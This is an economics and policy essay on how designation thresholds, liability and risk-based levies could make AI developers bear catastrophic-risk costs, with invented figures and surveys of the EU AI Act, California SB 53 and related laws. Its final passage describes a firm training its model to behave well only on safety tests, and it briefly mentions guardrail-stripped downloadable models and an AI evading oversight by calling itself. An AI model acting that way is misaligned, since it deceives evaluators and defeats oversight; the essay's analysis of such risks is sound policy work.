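# Designation Thresholds, Liability and Taxes as Instruments for Controlling AI Risk

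## The external cost of dangerous AI capabilities and three ways to correct it

Designation thresholds, liability and risk-based levies are three legal instruments a government can use to make AI developers take account of the harm their systems may do to other people. A designation threshold is a criterion that triggers legal duties once a model or developer meets it. Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A risk-based levy is a charge the developer pays beforehand, in proportion to the expected harm. All three address dangerous capabilities, which are things an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as giving substantial help to someone planning a biological or cyber attack. Much of the theory comes from earlier work in which economists compared such instruments, mostly for controlling pollution and accidents.

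### Why a developer's best decision can be a bad one for everyone else

Economists call this problem an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the traditional example of pollution. A factory owner counts wages, fuel and sales, but not the neighbours' medical bills or the tourists who stay away, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay those costs. Pigou argued more generally in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, that industrialists care about the private return on their operations and not the social one, and that self-interest leads them to misallocate resources where the two differ. Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm.

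The risks of advanced AI fit the definition of an external cost well. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that training and deploying the most capable systems creates risks that developers do not bear, including that a system helps terrorists build a bioweapon. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) adds that developers and their customers take most of the benefit while third parties carry most of the risk. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most of the 24 risks covered to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers.

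Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that people who stand to suffer from pollution can pay the polluter to stop. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, gives the example of a firm whose smoke does $1,000 of harm and which could prevent it with a $100 scrubber. Even with no law, a neighbour would gain by offering the firm any sum between $100 and $1,000 to install it. Such bargains fail when the victims are too many to organise, don't know who will injure them, or don't know that they are at risk. All three conditions hold for an engineered epidemic, whose victims cannot be identified in advance and so cannot make a developer an offer.

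*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) expresses the divergence as two different rules for releasing a model. In simplified form, suppose that one more user would pay *v* for access, which would cause expected harm *e* to each of *N* households. The developer's own expected harm is χ*e*, where χ is 0 if the developer escapes the harm entirely and 1 if it suffers as much as one household. The developer releases the model if *v* ≥ χ*e*, while a planner acting for everybody releases it only if *v* ≥ (*N* + χ)*e*. With χ at 1 and a million households, the developer counts about one millionth of the harm. Both would release a very safe model and withhold a sufficiently dangerous one, but the developer would also release a wide range of models in between that the planner would withhold.

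Developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that Anthropic did so with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks first. This is consistent with their theory, in which a developer that bears some of the harm can gain from a trial. The developer would still tend to run the trial on more people than the planner would, because it counts less of the harm that the trial may do.

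In a race, the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, including the developer who caused it, deters developers less than one might expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, where each player's loss from a catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. Each player compares deploying with letting the rival deploy, and the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of that comparison, however large it is. The cancellation is exact only if the rival would be just as likely to cause the catastrophe. A cost that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system does not cancel, and in the model it raises the value a system must offer before either player will deploy it.

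### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and they are not estimates for any real model or firm.

A firm has trained a model that would earn it $5bn. Releasing the model without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $800bn of harm to other people, an expected harm of $8bn. Safeguards costing $1bn would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected harm to $0.8bn. The firm has $100bn of assets.

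| Choice | Earnings | Safeguards | Expected harm to others | Gain to the unregulated firm | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | $5bn | none | $8bn | $5bn | −$3bn |
| Release with safeguards | $5bn | $1bn | $0.8bn | $4bn | $3.2bn |
| No release | none | none | none | zero | zero |

Society does best if the firm releases the model with safeguards, for a net gain of $3.2bn. The firm does best by skipping them, because it gains $5bn instead of $4bn. That choice is worse for society than not releasing the model at all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the same pattern for firms that deploy AI agents: as their exposure to liability approaches zero, their spending on checking the agents falls towards the minimum.

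The safeguards cost $1bn and lower the chance of the catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points. The firm would therefore buy them voluntarily only if it stood to lose at least about $111bn in the catastrophe, which is more than everything it owns.

In the table, the firm's earnings are the whole benefit of the AI model. This is right if the firm charges users the model's full value to them, as the monopolist does in the economic model of Guerreiro and colleagues. If the AI model is worth more to users than they pay, society's gain from its release rises by the same amount with or without safeguards, so release with safeguards is still better by $6.2bn.

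The yardstick for comparing instruments is the sum of precaution costs and expected harm. In Shavell's notation, *x* is spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm if the accident happens. The social aim is to make

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

as small as possible. Without safeguards the sum is 0 + 8, or $8bn. With them it is 1 + 0.8, or $1.8bn. Where spending can vary smoothly, the best level is the one at which a further dollar of precaution lowers expected harm by exactly a dollar. The formula ranks levels of care for a firm that does release. Whether it should release at all depends on whether the benefit exceeds the smallest attainable sum, and $5bn exceeds $1.8bn. Release with safeguards is therefore what economists call the first-best, the outcome that a fully informed planner would choose.

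The yardstick treats a 1% chance of losing $800bn as being as bad as a certain loss of $8bn. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its individual losses will want more caution than the formula implies. The harm *h* also has to include losses that have no market price, especially deaths, and Shavell expects courts to misjudge such losses.

### The three instruments

With a designation threshold, a legislature or regulator sets the criterion and the duties in advance. The developer complies before any harm has happened, often before release. Officials must be able to tell whether a model meets the criterion, which is easy if the criterion is a proxy such as training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) and harder if it is the dangerous capability itself. To choose the duties well, they also need to know what precautions cost and how much harm they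 prevent. If the model in the example meets the criterion and the duty is to install the safeguards, the firm installs them and keeps $4bn.

Under a risk-based levy, also known as a Pigouvian tax, the developer pays for expected harm before any harm occurs and decides how to respond to the charge. The state has to estimate the expected harm separately for each level of precaution. A levy of $8bn on release without safeguards and $0.8bn on release with them leaves the firm with −$3bn or $3.2bn respectively, which equals the net benefit to society in each case. A flat levy of $0.8bn on every release would give the firm no reason to add safeguards, because it would owe the same amount either way and would still save $1bn by leaving them out. Weil doubts that a state could estimate these sums well for AI, because it is much less clear how a laboratory's particular actions contribute to the risk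 than how a ton of carbon dioxide contributes to climate change.

Under liability, legislators and courts set the rule in advance, but a court sets the sum only after harm has occurred and someone has sued. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm it caused however careful it was, so the court must establish the harm and its cause. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so the court must also determine what the developer did and what reasonable care would have been. If the firm could pay any sum, which it could not with only $100bn, its expected bill under strict liability would be $8bn without safeguards and $0.8bn with them, the same as under the levy. Under negligence, with the safeguards as the standard of care, its expected bill would be $8bn without them and nothing with them. The firm would install the safeguards under either rule.

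When everyone knows every figure and the firm can pay, all three instruments lead to release with safeguards. Shavell gives the general result that a state with complete information can reach the best outcome through regulation, a tax or liability. But the developer bears the remaining $0.8bn of expected harm under a levy or strict liability, while the public bears it under a designation threshold or negligence.

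### Fines, bans and compensation

A levy on AI risk, unlike a fine, is a price in the terms of Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, which defines a price as a payment for doing something the law permits and a sanction as a punishment for doing something it forbids. A developer that pays the levy and releases its model anyway has done nothing unlawful. The US Supreme Court had to make this distinction in 2012, when it ruled on a law that told most Americans to hold health insurance or pay what the statute called a "penalty". The Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) explains that the majority upheld the payment as a tax despite the label. For many people it cost far less than insurance, and those who paid it had broken no law.

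The difference affects how high the charge should be. A fine only has to be large enough, given the odds of getting caught, to make breaking the rule unprofitable, but a levy has to match the harm because the developer will use it to decide how much to spend on precautions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) warns that firms may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. The fine then works as a levy whose amount was not based on the harm.

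A designation also differs from a ban because a developer whose model crosses the threshold may still release it after meeting certain duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for instance, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A ban in the example would avoid the $8bn of expected harm but would also forgo the $3.2bn that society gains from a careful release. A duty that costs more than the model would earn has the same effect as a ban, however, because the developer will not release the model.

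Liability and compensation are harder to separate, because a successful lawsuit delivers both. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in Lawfare that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) lets injured people sue for compensation and gives companies a reason to adopt safer practices. But the amount the victim receives can differ from the amount the developer pays. If a public fund promised to compensate every victim in full, the firm in the example would still compare $5bn with $4bn and skip the safeguards. Weil criticises the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 on these grounds, because it capped the liability of American nuclear operators, required them to insure up to the cap and left the public with the rest. Weil considers it a sensible model for AI only if the purpose of liability is to get victims paid. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*,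 similarly expect insurance to do little to make firms bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the firms are already liable for it. Conversely, a levy makes the developer pay, but victims receive none of the money unless the law sets it aside for them, as Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.

### The three unknowns

Governments do not have the information in the table above for every real model. If they did, the choice of instrument would matter much less. How the instruments compare therefore depends on which information is missing.

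One gap in the example is the harm curve, the relation between how far a developer takes a risky activity and the expected harm. The example covers only two points on that curve, with and without safeguards. A real developer also chooses how capable to make a model and how many people to give it to, and each step up adds some expected harm, called the marginal harm. Going slightly too far is a modest mistake if marginal harm stays about the same from step to step, but it could be ruinous if marginal harm rises sharply past some level of capability.

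The cost of the safeguards is also uncertain. If they cost $4.5bn, releasing with them would lose society $0.3bn, and the best choice would be not to release at all. A firm required to install them would release anyway, because it would still make a $0.5bn profit, but a firm that also faced the $0.8bn levy would not.

The developer has probably seen test results that the regulator has not, and it may also be too optimistic about its own product. Suppose the firm believes that the chance of disaster without safeguards is 0.1% rather than 1%, and that safeguards would cut it to 0.01%. Even if the firm were strictly liable and able to pay all damages in full, it would expect the safeguards to cost $1bn and save it only $0.72bn in damages, so it would leave them out.

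## Designation thresholds: what they fix and where they err

A designation threshold binds even a company that underestimates its model's danger, because the duty depends on a fact about the model or the company, regardless of what the company believes. How well the threshold works therefore depends largely on which fact lawmakers choose.

### The parts of a threshold

A designation threshold consists of a measure, such as training compute, a test result or the developer's revenue, and a cut-off, the value at which the law starts to apply. It also carries duties, which can be as light as publishing a document or as heavy as a ban on release. Some body has the power to revise the measure, cut-off and duties as the technology changes. The cut-off alone is a poor guide to how much a threshold constrains developers, since a low cut-off with trivial duties may constrain them less than a high one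 with strict duties.

Current AI laws rely mainly on training compute, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications), with cut-offs at 10^25 and 10^26. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would do 4 × 10^19 a second in total. It would pass 10^25 in just under three days and 10^26 in about 29.

### The laws as they stand

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (text as amended in July 2026), a model is in this class if technical evaluation shows "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Compute therefore serves as evidence of capability, and Article 52 lets a developer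 argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 sets two thresholds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500m in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large frontier developers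 must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident.

A large developer can owe at most $1m per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so it sets no fine for them if they breach their duties.

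New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, to take effect in January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed a third state law on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three states as nearly identical. Illinois mainly adds a requirement that independent outsiders audit developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

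| Law | Measure and cut-off | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations (a presumption), tested capabilities, or a Commission decision | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500m revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | $1m per violation |
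| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Close to California's | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Close to California's |

A federal law could still override all three state laws. KPMG (2026) warns that federal policy may override some of them, but thinks they could become a national standard in practice if Congress does nothing.

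### A number that is not a limit

Economists distinguish instruments that set a price from instruments that set a quantity. An emissions cap is a quantity instrument because it limits how many tons may be emitted. A compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, triggers duties. A developer that carries them out may exceed the threshold by any amount and release any number of models above it. The law therefore fixes a proxy for risk and a list of duties, but not the amount of risk. Weitzman's formula for choosing between prices and quantities compares a price with a true cap, so it fits this kind of threshold only loosely.

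SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework the thresholds at which it would consider a model's capabilities dangerous and the precautions it would then take, but the statute deliberately sets neither. Brookings describes California as having chosen transparency and disclosure over control or restrictions on capability. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

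That is a fair reason for lawmakers not to write technical specifications into a statute. Without them, though, the duty can be much weaker than in the running example, where the firm had to install $1bn of safeguards. Suppose the firm promises those safeguards in its SB 53 framework and then leaves them out. It has broken the law, but it owes at most $1m per violation, so the state would have to prove a thousand violations before the fines matched the saving. A 3% fine under the EU Act would match the saving once the firm's yearly turnover reached about $33bn. If the firm had never promised the safeguards, leaving them out would not break its SB 53 framework. Customers and courts may punish a broken promise more than the Attorney General can, but the threshold does not create that part of the incentive.

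### Errors on either side of the line

Any proxy will sort some models wrongly. A second model might also earn $5bn but have only a 0.001% chance of causing the same $800bn of harm. Its expected harm is $8m, which makes it harmless by comparison. If it crosses the threshold, its developer must still spend $1bn on safeguards. If those safeguards cut the risk tenfold, as they do for the dangerous model, they prevent $7.2m of expected harm, and society is about $993m worse off than if the firm had released the model without them. If the harmless model would earn only $600m, the developer will drop it, and society loses a product with a net value of $592m.

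The dangerous model may fall below the threshold. The firm then releases it without safeguards, and society loses $3bn instead of gaining $3.2bn from a careful release. This error costs $6.2bn, about as much as wrongly designating six harmless models. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile if at least one in seven of the additional models it covers is dangerous.

The best cut-off depends heavily on how much the duty costs. Suppose crossing it triggered only a $10m test that perfectly identified dangerous models, and only those models then had to carry the safeguards. A false alarm would waste only $10m, so lowering the cut-off would be worthwhile even if just one in 620 of the extra models were dangerous. Real tests are imperfect, so the true figure would be less favourable, but lighter duties would still make a low cut-off on a crude measure easier to justify, because each false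 alarm would cost less.

Critics raised both errors in the debate over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they argued that the bill's compute threshold, which could not include other measures as the technology developed, might capture routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Legislators acknowledged the second problem when they passed SB 53 a year later. The law's findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

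The revenue test creates further gaps, since a company with $400m in revenue can train a model with more than 10^26 operations without having to give the state a safety framework. Legislators accepted this to spare small companies, which is a reasonable aim, but an epidemic caused with a model's help would do as much damage whatever the developer's revenue.

EU law has a partial remedy for each error. The Commission can designate a dangerous model trained with little compute, and a developer can try to show that a model above the threshold is not dangerous. Both remedies require officials to examine individual models, which a compute threshold is supposed to spare them.

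### Stopping just short

A threshold also gives a developer whose model would end up slightly above it a reason to stop slightly below, because the full cost of the duties applies as soon as the model crosses. Suppose that the last stretch of training would raise a model's earnings from $4.4bn to $5bn, but that crossing the threshold would bring the $1bn safeguard duty. The developer would make $4bn by crossing and $4.4bn by stopping short, so it stops and releases a slightly less dangerous model without the safeguards. If that model has a 0.9% chance of causing the $800bn of harm, its expected harm is $7.2bn and society loses $2.8bn on the release.

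A developer gains from staying below a threshold only if the duties triggered by crossing it would cost more than crossing would add to its earnings. SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, so a company trying to build the best model on the market will seldom gain from staying below the law's threshold. If a mandate cost $1bn, developers could gain from doing so fairly often, especially those a little behind the leaders.

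A developer can also try to build a powerful model while staying under the thresholds. SB 53 blocks two of the simpler ways to do this. It counts affiliates' revenues together, so splitting a company in two does not help. It also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later rounds of training that adapt a model or reward it for good answers), so stopping the main training run early and finishing with those methods does not help either. But a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique known as distillation, and the statute does not specify whether the large model's compute counts towards the small model's total. Models can also perform better by using more compute when they answer a question, and a count of training compute does not include this.

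### Cut-offs that age

A compute threshold set today will identify dangerous models less accurately in a few years, even if every developer is honest. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute halved every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and a dangerous model could then fall far below California's threshold. Over the same period, cheaper chips and larger budgets will push ordinary models above it.

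The second effect has already reached Europe. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the EU's cut-off dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so through secondary legislation (a delegated act), without reopening the whole Act. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

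Updating the threshold is difficult because the two effects call for opposite corrections. Raising the cut-off would release the ordinary models but also any dangerous ones that developers had trained cheaply, while lowering it would catch those dangerous models along with many harmless ones. California's reviewers have instructions to keep the definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which in practice means raising the cut-off. But a model that could help someone build a weapon this year will still be able to next year, when it is no longer at the frontier. Raising the cut-off as the frontier advances makes sense if the main worry is unfamiliar capabilities, or if society builds defences against the older ones in the meantime. Otherwise, it exempts models that are as dangerous as they were before.

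### Why draw a bright line anyway

The criteria that California's reviewers must consider partly explain why a compute cut-off still appeals. They must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it (preferably before training begins), how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three. A developer plans its training run, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use. An inspector can check the total against the number of chips, the time they ran and the cloud provider's invoices, without having to settle what the model can do.

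A regulator with twenty staff could probably enforce a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it would struggle to estimate the probability of a catastrophe for every new model, which is roughly what a risk-based levy would require. Most companies can also see at once that they are nowhere near the threshold, so they don't need to hire a lawyer to find out whether the law applies.

Unlike liability, a threshold also works before any harm occurs. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. If an inspector finds before release that safeguards are missing, the firm can still install them.

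These advantages support using a compute threshold to decide which developers to examine, but they are a much weaker reason to impose $1bn of safeguards on every model that crosses it.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

The obvious alternative is to test for the dangerous capability itself. A rule might apply to any model that substantially helps a novice trying to make a pathogen, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This rule does not become outdated as algorithms improve, and a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. It also would not cover the harmless model in the example.

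Under a capability criterion, a developer cannot know in advance whether the law will apply, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The company may already be using the model internally by the time the results arrive. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A weak attempt to get dangerous help out of a model will make it look safer than it is, and a developer that faces $1bn of duties if its model fails has little reason to try hard. This is the main argument for having somebody else do the testing, and it applies whether or not testing before release is the best policy overall.

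Existing laws combine compute and capability criteria. In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, which testing can in principle confirm or overturn. In California, exceeding the compute threshold requires a large developer to set its own capability thresholds. The company therefore decides what counts as dangerous in California, whereas in the EU the Commission can overrule the company's judgment.

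### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, now wants the government to set rules for AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI systems, and control of the pace at the frontier.

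The testing principle goes well beyond any of the laws in the table. Government agencies or outside organisations they license would test every frontier model for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If the government found the risk to the public unacceptable, it could block the model's release, its training or its use inside the company. Amodei asks for a defined administrative procedure so that officials do not make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret. The argument for compulsion is that one company that defects can endanger everyone, even if the others are careful.

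In September, Amodei suggested two ways to control the pace: limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Better safeguards would allow a developer to continue training under a capability threshold, whereas even doubling its safety spending would gain it no extra room to train under a compute limit. Parekh calls the combined result close to "a license to train", and it is closer to a true quantity instrument than SB 53, since officials would limit how capable a model may be with a given level of protection. They would also have to judge how much protection is enough, which would bring back much of the difficulty of estimating risk.

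Amodei argues that a company should still be liable for harm it causes through a lack of reasonable care, even if it complies with these rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this argument with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's negligence standard is milder than the proposals to make designated models subject to strict liability.

A company that asks for regulation of its own industry invites suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms bend the rules to their own advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and asked whether the industry should police itself. The November essay partly answers this point by giving the decisions to public agencies and warning against trusting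 large technology companies to regulate themselves, but Anthropic would still have helped design the rules.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objected more specifically that the plan consists of fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb, and that it does not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

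Fixed costs do fall harder on smaller firms. A $1bn duty leaves $4bn to a firm whose model earns $5bn, but it rules out a model that would earn $800m. Whether that is a bad result depends on how dangerous the smaller model is. If it is as dangerous as the one in the running example, society would lose $1bn on it even with the safeguards, and it should stay off the market. If it is as safe as the harmless one, the duty destroys $792m of value and removes a competitor. Much of the capture objection is therefore an objection to false alarms, which also benefit large firms.

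How far Sacks's objection applies to small custom models depends on whom the law covers. SB 53 would leave out nearly all of them, because its definition of a frontier developer includes only companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A business that adapts another company's large model uses far less. Amodei's proposal is also for frontier models, and a federal law with a definition like California's would exempt the businesses Sacks has in mind. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their guardrails. If the advocates are right, the exemption that addresses Sacks's objection would also leave some dangerous models uncovered. A capability criterion could cover those models and leave out other small ones, but every small developer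 would then need a way to pay for the tests.

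## Levies on AI risk and the problem of what to tax

Under a levy, a slightly more dangerous model costs its developer slightly more, so developers gain no special advantage by stopping just short of a line, as they can with the threshold at 10^26 operations. But a levy needs an amount for every model, and the things a tax office can easily count in an AI company, such as its chips or sales, are poor measures of how dangerous its models are.

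### The ideal levy

In Shavell's notation, the ideal levy is *p*(*x*)*h*, the expected harm to others when the developer spends *x* on precautions. A developer that owes this levy minimises its own costs by minimising *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the same sum that society wants to minimise. The levy works because it falls as precautions improve. In the running example, the safeguards lower the levy from $8bn to $0.8bn, so the firm spends $1bn to save $7.2bn. The state also collects the money while the firm still has it. The firm can pay $8bn out of its $100bn of assets, but it could not pay $800bn in damages.

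The table compares the firm's gain under this levy with its gain under two flat charges. The token charge applies to each small unit of text the model processes and totals $0.5bn.

| Levy | Gain without safeguards | Gain with safeguards | The firm's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm ($8bn or $0.8bn) | −$3bn | $3.2bn | Release with safeguards |
| Flat $8bn on release | −$3bn | −$4bn | No release |
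| Flat charge per token | $4.5bn | $3.5bn | Release without safeguards |

The flat $8bn levy is the right sum for the dangerous version of the model, but the firm would owe it for the safe version too, so it releases neither and society forgoes $3.2bn. The token charge, like the flat $0.8bn levy, leaves the firm $1bn better off without safeguards, and raising the charge does not help. At $4.5bn, the firm would still make $0.5bn without safeguards and lose $0.5bn with them. Above $5bn, it would not release either version.

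A tax on tokens can still reduce harm that grows with use, because people use a product less when it costs more. It might discourage someone who sends millions of fraudulent emails, but someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only a few conversations and would hardly notice the tax.

The state does not have to estimate the harm exactly. If its figures for both versions of the model are wrong by the same factor, the firm will still install the safeguards and release the model as long as those figures are between about one seventh of the truth and five times the truth. A mistake about how much the safeguards reduce harm matters more. If officials thought that the safeguards cut expected harm only from $8bn to $7.5bn, the firm would owe more than it could earn either way and would release nothing. The example also understates the effect of errors because the firm has only two levels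 of precaution to choose from. Where a firm can vary its spending on precaution smoothly, any error in how fast the charge falls as spending rises will change how much the firm spends.

### Compute and training data

Training compute would be an easy base for a levy, for the same reasons that it makes an easy threshold. To raise $8bn from a training run of 10^26 operations, the state would have to charge $80 per 10^18 operations, or about $115 an hour for each chip in the data centre described earlier. The levy would be the same with or without the safeguards, and the harmless model from the previous section would also owe $8bn if it took as much compute to train, although its expected harm is only $8m.

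A compute tax could even make a catastrophe more likely, because developers also use compute to make models safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between capability, *C*, and safety, *S*. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

*S*^α / *C*^(θβ)

where α and β measure how fast safety and capability improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it grows more capable. When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes everyone safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

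To see why, suppose that a tax leads a developer to halve both kinds of spending, and that α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 41%, because the developer now has a much less capable system to control. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16%, because the lost safety work outweighs the reduction in capability. Nobody knows θ for future systems. Jensen and colleagues also found their equilibria numerically, in a model where no developer can drop out of the race, so their condition is more useful as a warning than as a guide to setting a tax rate.

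A state could exempt compute used for safety research from the levy, but developers would then have a reason to apply that label to as much of their work as possible. Much of their work serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and easier to sell.

Developers could also avoid a compute tax by training more efficiently or training abroad. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* points out that AI firms have already begun looking abroad for data centre sites. A government could respond by taxing every model sold in its territory on the compute used to train it, wherever that training took place, but its inspectors would then have to verify training runs in other countries.

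*Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would instead tax training data, with the stated aim of slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence and reducing existential risk. One commenter objected that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds significant risk and later companies add somewhat less, and suggested charging only models near or beyond the state of the art. This is closer to the ideal levy, which charges for the harm that a release adds, because a model adds less harm if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. But the commenter would measure the state of the art by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), so a developer could lower its bill by training a smaller model for longer.

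### Tokens

Language models read and write in tokens, which are often fragments of words, and companies commonly bill by the token. A tax on tokens therefore rises with how much people use a model. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose such a tax to deal with AI's economic risks, including unemployment and falling tax revenue, which they contrast with the risks from dangerous capabilities.

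Tokens are hard to measure. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the software that splits it up, and only the company running the model sees the whole process, so it can misreport the count. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers audit AI companies in three stages. The provider would first check token counts from outside, then fall back on a standard rate based on average usage, and finally inspect the system from within. But some AI companies run models in their own data centres, so they would in effect be auditing themselves.

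A token tax misses some of the most dangerous uses of AI. A company that runs its own model internally sells no tokens, and neither does a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download. The developer also cannot withdraw the model later. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes should apply upstream, close to the developer, when harm is irreversible in this way, and downstream when harm grows with use. Mowshowitz argues in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that a tax would not stop a dangerous AI from making calls to itself, because no tax collector would be there to block the calls until the tax was paid.

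### Revenue and profit

Revenue is the simplest of these bases to administer because companies already keep accounts of it and tax authorities already audit them. But it tracks risk about as loosely as tokens do. A company can reduce its taxable AI revenue by selling AI as part of a larger product or by selling it cheaply to an affiliate, and a model it uses only internally may bring in no revenue.

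Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may suit the catastrophic and biological risks of large models, because they fall on the firms that gain most from building such models. They acknowledge that these taxes do not put a price on each additional harm. In the running example, a tax of half the firm's profit would leave it with $2.5bn without safeguards and $2bn with them, so the firm would still leave out the safeguards.

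Such a tax would also currently miss the developers it is meant for. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. A company that spends enough to show no profit can avoid a profits tax even while it builds more dangerous models.

### An assessed level of danger

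The last possible base is an assessment of the model itself. Officials or licensed evaluators would test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and the charge would depend on the result. It is the only one of the four bases that would fall when the firm in the example installs its safeguards, but it is also by far the hardest to measure. Faivre and Cen call the capability, probability and expected harm involved in catastrophic risk "inherently speculative".

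They also consider a simpler version, in which a company pays a general tax but earns a reduction by doing well on published safety tests. They worry that companies will satisfy the tests without reducing the underlying risk. In the running example, suppose the firm could spend $100m to train its model to behave well only on the tests. It would pay the $0.8bn levy and keep $4.1bn, compared with $3.2bn if it installed real safeguards. To deter this, the expected penalty for cheating would have to exceed $0.9bn. If auditors caught one cheat in ten, the fine would have to exceed $9bn.

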